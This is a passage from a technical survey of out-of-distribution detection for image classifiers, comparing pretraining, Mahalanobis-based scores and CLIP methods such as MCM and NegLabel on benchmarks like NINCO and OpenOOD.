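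Of the 64 classes, 35 come from Species, and most of the others are foods, household objects and scenes. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose varied and difficult classes, so an FPR95 on NINCO is useful for comparing detectors but doesn't estimate how often a deployed system would fail.

NINCO comes with 17 "unit tests", each a set of 400 synthetic images that any reasonable detector should reject. Some are all black, white or grey, and others contain different kinds of noise. A camera with a blocked lens or a broken sensor could produce similar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues count a detector as failing a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

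The 64 classes also give the class-by-class results that CIFAR-10 is too small to provide. The best detector by average FPR95, a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k and scored by Mahalanobis distance, did very badly on some of them:

| Outlier class | Accepted as familiar | Usual wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Donut | 84% | Bagel |
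| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

ImageNet-21k has a fur seal class, and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21k labelled 92% of the fur seal photographs as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. Pretraining on that dataset can evidently teach a network to tell the two apart, yet the detector fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k accepted nearly all of the photographs as in-distribution. As with BiT on CIFAR-100, including the outlier class in the pretraining data was not enough for the detector to reject it.

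Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k did not help substantially more with the NINCO classes that overlap with it than with the others. This is some evidence that pretraining supplies generally useful features, although class names only roughly indicate what a network has seen. A species without its own class can still appear under a broader label, as fur seals do.

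### SSB-hard and the OpenOOD protocol

The other standard set of near outliers for ImageNet-1k is SSB-hard, part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark that *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) introduced. The benchmark takes its outlier classes from ImageNet-21k and grades them by their distance from the ImageNet-1k classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. SSB-hard now has 49,000 images in 980 classes. It contains many ID images, such as those in the outlier class "rainbow lorikeet", since ImageNet-1k has the class "lorikeet". It is also flawed as a test of pretraining, because a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k has normally trained on the benchmark's outlier classes, with labels. Only one NINCO class comes from ImageNet-21k.

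For ImageNet-1k, OpenOOD v1.5 uses SSB-hard and NINCO as near outliers, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far ones. Because almost any image resembles at least one of the thousand ID classes, Zhang, Yang and colleagues grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. They also kept the outlier images for tuning a method separate from those for testing it. An ordinary ResNet-50 with MSP had an AUROC of 76.02% on near outliers and 85.23% on far ones. The best method reached 82.16% on near outliers.

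The same benchmark nearly supplies a control that the CIFAR experiments lacked, a vision transformer without large-scale pretraining. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 and a Swin-T (another kind of transformer), both trained only on ImageNet-1k. Both classified about 5 points more accurately than the ResNet-50 but showed no clear advantage in detection. This suggests that the transformer architecture was not enough to produce the improvement of 2021. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out that the comparison is limited because most detection scores were designed for convolutional networks. Relative Mahalanobis distance, however, worked much better with the transformers.

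Zhang, Yang and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on two much more heavily pretrained models, using networks of the same size. For DINOv2, a successor to DINO, they trained only a linear classifier on the frozen features, and it beat the ordinary supervised network on both near and far outliers. CLIP, using only class names, was much better on far outliers, but its results on near ones were inconclusive.

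### The 296 models

Most comparisons of pretraining use one or two networks per dataset, so an accident of training can look like an effect of the data. Müller and Hein avoided this in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* by testing 296 vision transformers, all of the medium "base" size and all classifiers for ImageNet-1k. Of these, 222 came from a public collection pretrained with labels on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k. Their developers had systematically varied the training settings:

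- Weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero during training, was 0.03 or 0.1.
- Augmentation ranged from none to strong.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, was on or off.
- The learning rate for fine-tuning, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was 0.01 or 0.03.

The other 74 models started from CLIP and differed only in how their developers had fine-tuned them.

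On NINCO, the best detectors, by a clear margin, combined ImageNet-21k pretraining with Mahalanobis distance. The lowest FPR95 was 28.5%, with an AUROC of 94.6%. Max-Logit mostly gave an FPR95 between 45% and 60% on networks with the same pretraining. No model trained only on ImageNet-1k reached an FPR95 as low as 40% with any detection score.

The CLIP models did badly with feature-based scores, with FPR95 commonly above 90%. Max-Logit worked best for them, and in many cases CLIP pretraining improved detection only slightly, if at all, over training on ImageNet-1k alone. CLIP learned from far more data than ImageNet-21k contains, so a larger pretraining dataset did not by itself produce a better detector. Müller and Hein suspect that CLIP's training, which compares images with text by the angle between their vectors, arranges the features in a way that doesn't suit feature-based scores.

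That explanation may be too general. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) reports an FPR95 of 41.1% with nearest-neighbour distance for another CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. This figure isn't directly comparable because it is an average over the five OpenOOD outlier sets, some of which are easy. The result still makes a fault in all CLIP features unlikely, and the fine-tuning recipe may be responsible instead.

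Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k also helped the supervised models pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Müller and Hein measured them before and after, and detection on NINCO with Mahalanobis distance improved in every case. The FPR95 of the network that was best before fine-tuning fell from 38.6% to 29.4%. Others improved far more, in one case from 86.8% to 37.6%. These were all base-size networks, and *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that larger frozen models don't need fine-tuning.

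### Good on near outliers, bad on blank images

The most surprising result concerns the unit tests. Many networks that detected near outliers well with Mahalanobis distance accepted large numbers of the synthetic images. Three pairs of networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k without dropout show how much depended on details of training. The two networks in each pair differ only in the learning rate of fine-tuning:

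| Weight decay | Augmentation | Learning rate | Accuracy | FPR95, NINCO | FPR95, unit tests | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Strong | 0.03 | 83.6% | 30.9% | 38.9% | 10 of 17 |
| 0.1 | Strong | 0.01 | 83.9% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 0 of 17 |
| 0.1 | Light | 0.03 | 83.5% | 33.4% | 56.7% | 16 of 17 |
| 0.1 | Light | 0.01 | 84.4% | 29.4% | 0.5% | 0 of 17 |
| 0.03 | Medium | 0.03 | 84.5% | 33.1% | 58.5% | 13 of 17 |
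| 0.03 | Medium | 0.01 | 84.0% | 33.5% | 50.9% | 12 of 17 |

The full results for ViT-B/16 follow the same pattern. All 27 networks fine-tuned at the larger rate had an FPR95 between about 28% and 83% on the unit tests. At the smaller rate, FPR95 never exceeded 1% with the larger weight decay, but ranged from 0% to 57% with the smaller one. A developer could not have identified the faulty networks from their accuracy or NINCO results.

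The fault is in how the Mahalanobis score uses the features, since Max-Logit rejected nearly all the synthetic images when applied to the same networks. *Mahalanobis++*, a later paper by Müller and Hein, traces the problem to the effect of feature vector length on the score. The score's Gaussian assumption implies that vectors within a class have similar lengths, but in many networks the lengths vary a great deal, both within and between classes.

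A small example shows the effect. Suppose a class has its mean at (10, 0). Its images vary mainly in length, so the first feature has a variance of 25 and the second a variance of 1. If the features are Gaussian, a threshold of about 6 accepts 95% of the class. Now take two outliers that point in the same direction, 45 degrees away from the class mean:

- One has length 10 and lies at (7.1, 7.1). Its distance is 2.9²/25 + 7.1²/1, or about 51, and the detector flags it.
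- The other has length 2 and lies at (1.4, 1.4). Its distance is 8.6²/25 + 1.4²/1, or about 4.9, and the detector accepts it.

An all-black or all-grey image contains little for the network to respond to, so it often produces a short vector, like the second outlier. Dividing every vector by its length before scoring puts the two outliers at the same point, so they get the same score. *Mahalanobis++* makes this change and reports consistent improvements across 44 ImageNet models. The best of them, a large ConvNeXt V2, reached an FPR95 of 18.4% on NINCO. That is about 10 points lower than the best of the 296 vision transformers, but the network is also larger and of a different type, so we can't attribute the whole difference to rescaling.

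### Does a better classifier detect better?

*Open-Set Recognition* reports a strong correlation between how accurately a model classifies known classes and how well it detects unknown ones. From this, it concludes that a well-trained classifier with Max-Logit can match or beat more specialised methods. If the relationship held generally, scale would improve detection by improving classification accuracy, and developers could choose a detector by that accuracy.

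Some of the ImageNet results support this. Among vision transformers trained only on ImageNet-1k, Müller and Hein found a correlation of 0.88 between accuracy and Max-Logit detection on NINCO. They label it τ, which usually means Kendall's rank correlation. If so, the more accurate of two models was also the better detector in about 94% of pairs. Bitterwolf and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship for MSP across many architectures. Contaminated test sets probably didn't create the correlation in the earlier work, since hidden ID objects tend to count against the more accurate models.

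The relationship breaks down with other scores and other kinds of pretraining:

- When Bitterwolf and colleagues used the best score for each model instead of MSP, the linear relationship disappeared. The models without extra pretraining all performed at about the same level, whatever their accuracy. A BiT network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, with a fairly low accuracy of 82%, beat all of them clearly.
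- The models with CLIP pretraining, and one pretrained on a collection of 300 million images called JFT-300M, were among the most accurate in that study but detected outliers poorly.
- In *Mahalanobis++*, a SwinV2 network with an accuracy of 87.1% had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO with ordinary Mahalanobis distance. A less accurate vision transformer (84.5%) had 31.3%.
- Janiak and colleagues found that even accuracy gaps of more than 10% did not reliably correspond to better detection.

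A likely reason is that MSP and Max-Logit use the same outputs that the classifier uses to choose a class. A more accurate classifier tends to give its ID images higher top scores, which allows a stricter threshold. Mahalanobis distance depends on how the features are arranged, and two networks can classify equally well with very different arrangements.

Selective evidence may also have made the claim look more general than it is. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) found that some vision transformers were the best detectors in their large ImageNet comparison, but Müller and Hein point out that the comparison left out Mahalanobis distance and similar scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that 38.2% of the images in its outlier set were in-distribution.

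In results from Janiak and colleagues, the apparent effect of scale depends a lot on which score is used. The figures below are FPR95 for two families of vision transformer, averaged over the five OpenOOD outlier sets. The ViM score combines the logits with a measure of how far the features fall outside the main directions of the training data. "Scaled Mahalanobis" is their own variant of the Mahalanobis score.

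| Score | ViT-B, ImageNet-1k | ViT-B, ImageNet-21k | ViT-L, ImageNet-21k | DeiT3-B, ImageNet-1k | DeiT3-B, ImageNet-21k | DeiT3-L, ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.5% | 53.7% | 44.8% | 55.0% | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| Max-Logit | 50.4% | 40.7% | 29.8% | 59.2% | 64.3% | 65.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 50.0% | 47.7% | 34.3% | 47.5% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| ViM | 53.0% | 36.1% | 25.0% | 47.2% | 37.5% | 39.7% |
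| Scaled Mahalanobis | 45.5% | 35.8% | 25.3% | 43.2% | 35.5% | 33.4% |

In the ViT family, adding pretraining data and then enlarging the network improved every score. In the DeiT3 family, the same two steps worsened MSP and Max-Logit but improved nearest-neighbour and scaled Mahalanobis distance. Testing DeiT3 only with Max-Logit would therefore suggest that scale harms detection. The extra pretraining data lowered the FPR95 of scaled Mahalanobis distance by about 8 to 10 points in both families, but the larger network helped ViT much more than DeiT3.

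The scaled version divides a feature vector z by a power of its length:

φ(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

With β = 0 this leaves the vector unchanged, and with β = 1 it gives the rescaling in *Mahalanobis++*. Janiak and colleagues choose β for each network from ID data alone. They multiply the number of directions in which images vary within a small neighbourhood of feature space by how steeply the variance within classes falls from the largest direction to the smallest. Networks with a low product tended to be better detectors, so the researchers pick the β that gives the lowest product. This could help a developer who has no outliers to test on, whereas accuracy is a useful guide only for some scores. However, the evidence is a correlation across existing models, and a new kind of network might not follow it.

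### A harder test for foundation models

Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, argue that large pretrained models too easily reach very high scores when the outliers come from a separate dataset. Their benchmark instead uses datasets of textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models and common objects, and randomly splits the classes within each one, half as in-distribution classes and half as outliers. The car split, for example, requires telling 98 car models from 98 others, a much finer distinction than telling animals from house numbers.

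The first comparison used frozen networks, with the ID images serving only as reference points:

| Frozen network | Pretraining data | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, supervised | ImageNet-1k | 72.0% |
| ViT-B, DINO | ImageNet-1k | 73.0% |
| ViT-L, supervised | ImageNet-21k | 70.7% |
| BiT, supervised | ImageNet-21k | 76.7% |
| ViT-L, DINOv2 | LVD-142M | 79.8% |

Pretraining on the largest dataset gave the best result, but the other results don't follow dataset size. A large vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k did worse than a smaller one trained without labels on ImageNet-1k. BiT and ViT also rank in the opposite order from their results on CIFAR, where Fort and colleagues had fine-tuned both. DINOv2's FPR95 was 66.7%, meaning that it accepted about two-thirds of outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. On an older benchmark with ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset,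 a frozen DINOv2 had reached an AUROC of 92.5% and an FPR95 of 31.6%.

Fine-tuning on the ID classes raised DINOv2's average on the new benchmark to 88.6%. It also reduced the advantage of large-scale pretraining. The gap between the best network pretrained on ImageNet-1k and the best one pretrained on more data reached 10 points without fine-tuning but stayed below 6 with it.

The benefit was less clear when the ID images and the test images came in different styles, such as photographs and clip art. In this setting, Cappio Borlino and colleagues found that fine-tuning DINOv2 raised AUROC from 71.3% to 74.8% but worsened FPR95 from 80.8% to 83.2%. The scores of typical ID images and typical outliers had moved further apart, but the least typical ID images scored so low that accepting 95% of ID images let in more outliers. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks raised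 AUROC to 78.6%, which suggests that fine-tuning alone had lost some useful general knowledge.

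## CLIP when it is told the names of the outlier classes

The detectors in the earlier experiments used images of the ID classes to learn which inputs are familiar. CLIP can work from class names alone, including the names of outlier classes. Fort and colleagues used this for a weaker form of outlier exposure than their few-shot version. The developer supplies the names of the outlier classes but no images of them.

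### How CLIP compares an image with text

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors with the same number of dimensions. The similarity between an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In each training step, CLIP takes a batch of image-caption pairs and compares every image with every caption. For image i, the loss is

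−log [exp(c · sim(i, i)) / (the sum of exp(c · sim(i, k)) over all captions k)]

where sim(i, k) is the similarity between image i and caption k, and c is a scaling factor that CLIP also learns. The fraction is a softmax probability, so the loss falls as more of the probability goes to the image's own caption. A second term does the same for each caption across all the images.

To classify an image with CLIP, a developer puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the image's. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023) points out that these text vectors serve as the weights of a classifier's final layer. A developer can therefore add a class to CLIP by writing another phrase, without retraining the final layer as an ordinary classifier would require.

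### Two groups of names in one list

The procedure that Fort and colleagues used has four steps.

1. Put the names of the ID classes and the outlier classes in one list.
2. Compute the similarity between the image and each name.
3. Apply softmax to the similarities over the whole list.
4. Add up the probabilities of the ID names to get the familiarity score, as in the few-shot version.

Their formula leaves out the scaling factor, which *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) gives as 100 for the trained model. Without this factor, similarities of 0.27 and 0.29 would produce almost equal probabilities.

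Suppose the list has two ID names, wolf and fox, and two outlier names, dog and truck. The similarities below are invented:

| | Wolf (ID) | Fox (ID) | Dog (outlier) | Truck (outlier) | Familiarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a wolf, similarity | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 | |
| Photo of a wolf, probability | 84.4% | 4.2% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |
| Photo of a dog, similarity | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.18 | |
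| Photo of a dog, probability | 11.8% | 0.6% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.4% |

With only "wolf" and "fox" on the list, the softmax would give "wolf" 95.3% for both photos, because in each the similarity to "wolf" is 0.03 higher than the similarity to "fox". CLIP's vectors contain the information that the second photo looks more like a dog, but a score based on the ID names doesn't use it.

### Results for CLIP ViT-B/32

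Fort and colleagues tested a CLIP model whose image encoder is ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. They did not train it on either dataset.

| ID classes | Outliers | ID names only | Outlier names added | AUROC with outlier names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49% | The ten CIFAR-10 names | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17% | The hundred CIFAR-100 names | 94.68% |
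| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 93.05% | "number" | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.90% | "number" | 99.95% |

On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, giving CLIP the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from about 31% to 5%. CLIP did worse than most of the simple detectors without pretraining when it had only the ID names, but adding the outlier names brought it within a point of the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 (95.53% AUROC).

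The model is the same in both columns, so the improvement can't come from better features. CLIP had learned enough about dogs and trucks during pretraining to separate most of them from the CIFAR-100 classes, but this knowledge helped only once the outlier names were on the list. That fits the familiarity explanation for the gains since 2021, because a name is useful only if the model has learned what it refers to.

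CLIP is also a fairer comparison with the human estimate of 95.90% than the fine-tuned networks are, because both CLIP's scores and the human estimate relied only on class names. The closest equivalent to the human estimate is CLIP's score of 89.17% with the ten CIFAR-10 names. Even with all 110 names, CLIP scored slightly below the human estimate.

### Why both directions give 94.68%

The two CIFAR results are identical because they come from the same calculation, with the same 110 names and the same test images. For any image x, let p₁₀₀(x) be the total probability CLIP assigns to the CIFAR-100 names and p₁₀(x) the total for the CIFAR-10 names. These add up to 1, so p₁₀(x) = 1 − p₁₀₀(x).

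When CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset, the detector ranks an image a from CIFAR-100 and an image b from CIFAR-10 correctly if p₁₀₀(a) > p₁₀₀(b). When CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, it ranks them correctly if p₁₀(b) > p₁₀(a). Because p₁₀ = 1 − p₁₀₀, these conditions are equivalent, so the detector ranks the same pairs correctly whichever dataset is ID.

When CLIP is given only the ID names, the results differ between the two directions (69.49% and 89.17%) because one uses a hundred names and the other uses ten. Even with the full list, FPR95 can differ between directions because the threshold must accept 95% of a different set of images in each.

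With the full list, the task is classification over 110 names, in which only confusions between the two groups matter. The detector has no separate way to recognise that an image fits none of the names. The softmax depends only on the differences between similarities, so a photo of a violin with similarities of 0.16 to "wolf", 0.15 to "fox", 0.15 to "dog" and 0.14 to "truck" would get a familiarity score of 73%. The detector would accept it as an ID image at any threshold below that.

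### Correct names for harder classes

In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether CLIP misses near outliers because the model is too weak or because detectors give it only the ID names. In one experiment, they gave a CLIP ViT-B/16 the true outlier names. They scored each image by taking the highest probability of any ID name and subtracting a quarter of the highest probability of any outlier name. The table compares this with MCM, a version of MSP for CLIP that uses only the ID names.

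ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 are small sets of ImageNet classes with similar content, such as horses in one and zebras in the other. Each of the other four tests randomly splits one specialised dataset into ID and outlier classes.

| ID classes against outliers | AUROC, ID names only | AUROC, true outlier names | FPR95, ID names only | FPR95, true outlier names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20 | 98.71% | 99.80% | 5.00% | 0.20% |
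| ImageNet-20 against ImageNet-10 | 97.87% | 99.93% | 17.40% | 0.20% |
| Food | 91.75% | 97.79% | 43.38% | 11.34% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 84.88% | 95.58% | 63.92% | 29.17% |
| Car models | 68.71% | 83.71% | 83.99% | 58.31% |
| Bird species | 67.51% | 81.42% | 83.58% | 61.23% |

For everyday objects and animals, the names nearly eliminated the errors, so the missing names were the main problem. For cars and birds, the detector still accepted about 60% of the outliers even with the correct name of every outlier class, because the model often can't match the photo to the right name. Part of the improvement also reflects a weak starting point. Max-Logit with only the ID names reached 73.00% on birds and 74.80% on cars, and the true names add only 8 or 9 points.

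The first two rows also show that the symmetry depends on the score. The AUROCs in the two directions differ slightly because Cao and colleagues give the outlier names a quarter of the weight of the ID names. With equal weights, swapping the roles would change only the sign of the score, and the AUROCs would match.

### Wrong, partial and broad names

A wrong name can still help if it describes the outlier better than any ID name does. Cao and colleagues had a language model guess classes that look like the ID classes, and one guess for ImageNet-10 was "submarine". The outliers included no submarines, but photos of steam locomotives matched "submarine" better than anything else on the list, so the detector could flag them.

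Wrong outlier names can also match ID images. A container ship, one of the ImageNet-10 classes, looks something like a submarine. With three guesses per ID class and the usual weight of a quarter, FPR95 on ImageNet-10 fell from 5.00% to 4.20%, but with the full weight it rose to 32.60%. Giving uncertain names little weight reduces this risk, but also reduces their benefit when they are right.

The 500 guessed bird species probably included some of the real outliers, so they come closer to testing a partial list. They gave an AUROC of 73.41%, about the same as Max-Logit without any outlier names and 8 points below the result with the true names. On food, the guesses added only 0.2 points to the MCM result, compared with 6 points for the true names.

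Fort and colleagues tested outlier names that add no new information, which they made by putting "the opposite of" in front of each ID name. AUROC fell to 61.37% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and to 71.89% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, well below the results with ID names only. CLIP probably gives "wolf" and "the opposite of wolf" similar vectors, so a photo of a wolf matches both and loses much of its familiarity score.

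Descriptions of faults can fail in a similar way. *AA-CLIP* (2025) shows images of visibly damaged objects that CLIP matches more closely to descriptions of normal objects than of damaged ones. The text vectors for the two kinds of description are also very similar. Naming an object's fault is therefore less reliable than naming a different kind of object.

Very broad outlier names sometimes work surprisingly well. Liznerski and colleagues treated one class at a time as normal and all other classes in the dataset as outliers. They gave CLIP two phrases, "a photo of a" followed by the name of the normal class, and "a photo of something". The score depends only on how much better the first phrase fits the image than the second. The average AUROC was 98.5% on CIFAR-10, 97.1% on bird species and 90.2% on textures, but only 59.0% on handwritten digits. A method trained on images of the normal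 digit reached 97.6%, so the digits are not hard to tell apart, but CLIP evidently matches them poorly to their names.

The 97.1% on birds is much higher than the 81.42% that Cao and colleagues obtained from the same dataset with the exact outlier names, but the two tasks are very different. When only one species is normal, most of the other 199 look little like it, whereas with a hundred normal species, almost every outlier has a close relative among them.

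"Something" also becomes harder to use when the ID list is long, because it describes every ID image as well. "Number" covers all ten digits, but it worked against CIFAR because no CIFAR class has anything to do with numbers. An outlier name can safely be broad if it doesn't also cover ID classes, so "animal" would be a bad outlier name for a detector that has to accept wolves.

### When someone can name the outliers

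Fort and colleagues had in mind applications where developers have no images of the outliers but know their names or can describe them. This is plausible when the hazards are already listed, as they may be at a recycling plant that bans items such as batteries and gas canisters. CLIP has a good chance of separating these items from bottles and cardboard because they look quite different. The plant's operator can also add a new item to the list without collecting photographs or training anything.

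Known look-alikes are a harder case. A developer could easily list the poisonous mushrooms that people mistake for edible ones, because mushroom guides name them. But these species look very similar, so telling them apart resembles the test on bird species, where CLIP missed most outliers even when it was given their correct names.

In many other settings, nobody can list the outlier classes in advance. A service that accepts photos from the public can receive almost anything, and a new disease has no name when the first patients arrive. Cao and colleagues consider the true outlier names unavailable in realistic open-world use and report results that use them only for comparison. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise say that labelled outliers are typically unavailable in real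 applications. Some later methods generate the names automatically. Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, introduced one that proposes candidate names for each test image.

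## CLIP when it is given only the names of the ID classes

A developer who can't list the outlier classes can still give CLIP only the ID names. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Fort and colleagues' CLIP model had an AUROC about 25 points lower this way than when it was also given the outlier names. Most later work on CLIP tries to close that gap by finding something besides the ID names to compare each image with.

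### Maximum Concept Matching

The usual baseline is Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which Ming, Cai and colleagues introduced in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022). CLIP computes the similarity sₖ between the image and each ID name k, and the familiarity score is the highest softmax probability:

MCM(x) = maxₖ exp(sₖ/τ) / (the sum of exp(sⱼ/τ) over all ID names j)

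The temperature τ is the inverse of CLIP's scaling factor, so the trained factor of 100 corresponds to τ = 0.01. At this temperature, the MCM score depends almost entirely on how much more similar the image is to the best-matching name than to the next closest names. At τ = 1, the probabilities are nearly equal, and MCM ranks images roughly by the difference between their highest similarity and their average similarity across all the names.

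Suppose the ID list has four names, and CLIP receives photos of a golden retriever, a tolling retriever (a breed that is not on the list) and a bowl of soup. The similarities are invented:

| Photo | Golden retriever | Beagle | Tabby cat | School bus | MCM, τ = 0.01 | MCM, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever (ID) | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 99.3% | 26.9% |
| Tolling retriever (near outlier) | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 99.3% | 26.8% |
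| Bowl of soup (far outlier) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 53.4% | 25.3% |

The soup photo matches none of the names well, so no name scores far above the others. The tolling retriever photo matches all three animal names slightly less well than the golden retriever photo does, but its similarities are lower by about the same amount, and the softmax depends only on the differences between them. "Golden retriever" scores well above the other names because the list has no better name for the dog.

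Benchmark results show the same weakness. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports MCM results for a CLIP ViT-B/16 on the OpenOOD test, with ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset. The AUROC is 84.77% on far outliers but only 60.11% on near ones (SSB-hard and NINCO). An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet-1k images reached 76.02% on the same near outliers using MSP.

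### Guessing the missing names

One remedy is to generate names for other things the image might show. ZOC, the method of Esmaeilpour and colleagues, trains a caption generator that produces candidate names from CLIP's representation of each test image. CLIP then compares the image with the ID names and the candidates together, and the ID names' share of the probability is the familiarity score. If the generator produces "soup" for the third photo, that name can take probability away from the ID names and lower the score.

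ZOC works poorly when there are many ID classes. With ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset and four sets of far outliers (plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and Textures), ZOC had an average FPR95 of 85.19%, compared with 43.93% for MCM. Hu and colleagues say that the generator often fails to produce useful names when the ID list is long. This is probably because captions use general words such as "dog", which describes the tolling retriever but also every ID dog.

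Language models can generate more specific names for possible outliers, and EOE, a method by Cao and colleagues, uses these as outlier names. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a multimodal model, which also takes images as input. Its method, MM-OOD, handles near outliers in three steps.

1. For each ID class, average the CLIP features of its images and pick the photo closest to the average.
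2. Show LLaVA, a multimodal model with 7 billion parameters, that photo and the class name, and ask for classes that look similar but belong to a different group. The prompt includes sample answers, such as "gray wolf", "black stone" and "red panda" for a husky.
3. Add the guesses to the list and score test images as in EOE.

The first step requires photos of the ID classes, so MM-OOD uses more than names. Xu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, with each serving as the outliers for the other:

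| Method | FPR95, ImageNet-10 as ID | FPR95, ImageNet-20 as ID | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Logit | 12.80% | 6.72% | 97.98% |
| MCM | 5.72% | 9.05% | 98.50% |
| EOE | 7.01% | 6.37% | 98.65% |
| MM-OOD | 3.84% | 5.18% | 98.97% |
| True outlier names | 0.20% | 0.20% | 99.87% |

MM-OOD made fewer errors than EOE, but many more than CLIP with the true names. The differences between the practical methods are also hard to interpret, because the setup can matter more than the method. Cao and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 17.40% for MCM with ImageNet-20 as the ID dataset, almost twice the figure in this table.

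Xu and colleagues found that when LLaVA was shown an ID photo to generate names for far outliers, the names were too close to the ID classes. They instead use language models to group the ID classes into broad categories and propose something unlike them. An image generator then produces a picture of the proposal, and LLaVA is given that picture before it generates the final name.

This procedure gains little over simpler ones. With bird species as the ID classes, its average FPR95 was 3.90%, compared with 4.30% for random words from WordNet and 3.86% for Max-Logit, which uses no outlier names. With ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset, its best average FPR95 was 57.34%. MCM, which also uses no outlier names, averaged 43.93% on the same outlier sets in a different paper, so guessing outlier names may well have made detection worse when the ID list was long.

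### Ten thousand unrelated names

NegLabel, from *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), doesn't guess what the image shows. It takes a large vocabulary, usually WordNet, and keeps the names that are least similar to the ID names, typically 10,000 of them. CLIP compares every image with the ID names and these negative names together:

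NegLabel(x) = (the sum of exp(sⱼ/τ) over the ID names) / (the sum of exp(sⱼ/τ) over the ID and negative names)

Fort and colleagues used this same score with the true outlier names. A negative name can help by describing the outlier, as "soup" would in the example, but unrelated names can also help because there are so many of them.

Suppose each of the 10,000 negative names has a similarity of 0.20 with both dog photos above, and τ is 0.01. For the golden retriever, the best ID name has a similarity of 0.31, so each negative name has exp(−11), or about 0.00002, times the weight of that name. All 10,000 together have 0.17 times its weight, and the score is 86%. For the tolling retriever, the best similarity is 0.29, so the negative names together have 1.23 times the weight of the best ID name. The score is then 45%, which separates two photos that MCM could not.

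The negative names in effect provide a fixed standard against which the best ID name is a slightly poor match. Detecting near outliers this way is fragile, because a blurred photo of a golden retriever might also have a similarity of only 0.29.

The rule for choosing names creates another problem. It favours names unlike any ID name, so the names it is most likely to leave out are those of near outliers. For example, it will tend to discard "tolling retriever" as too similar to "golden retriever". With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, NegLabel raised the far-OOD AUROC from MCM's 76.00% to 89.68%, while the near-OOD AUROC fell slightly, from 71.00% to 70.58%.

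The rule can also err in the other direction and keep names that fit ID images. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, correct for this statistically. They treat the vocabulary as a mixture in which a share π of the words match some ID class and the rest are true negatives. If A is the average of exp(s/τ) over the whole vocabulary and B is its average over the matching words, the average over the true negatives must be

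(A − πB) / (1 − π)

For example, if A is 10, B is 16 and π is 0.5, the true negatives average (10 − 8)/0.5 = 4. This calculation doesn't require identifying which words are the true negatives. Peng and colleagues estimate A from 12,000 representative words and B from slightly altered copies of the ID names' vectors, and they set π to 0.5. They did not test near outliers, but on the four far-outlier sets the method lowered the average FPR95 from NegLabel's 25.40% to 22.37%.

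### Teaching CLIP to say no

CLIPN keeps the list of ID class names but changes the model. Ordinary CLIP handles phrases such as "the opposite of wolf" badly, so CLIPN trains a second text encoder, with learned prompt words, to represent the absence of a class. At test time, the detector can find the ID name that best matches the image, say "golden retriever", and check whether the image fits that name or its "no" version better.

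Training CLIPN requires an additional dataset, but not images of the outlier classes. Its average FPR95 on the four far-outlier sets was 31.10%, better than MCM but worse than NegLabel, which needs no training. Near outliers are a harder test, because the "no" version of "golden retriever" has to match a tolling retriever without matching any golden retriever.

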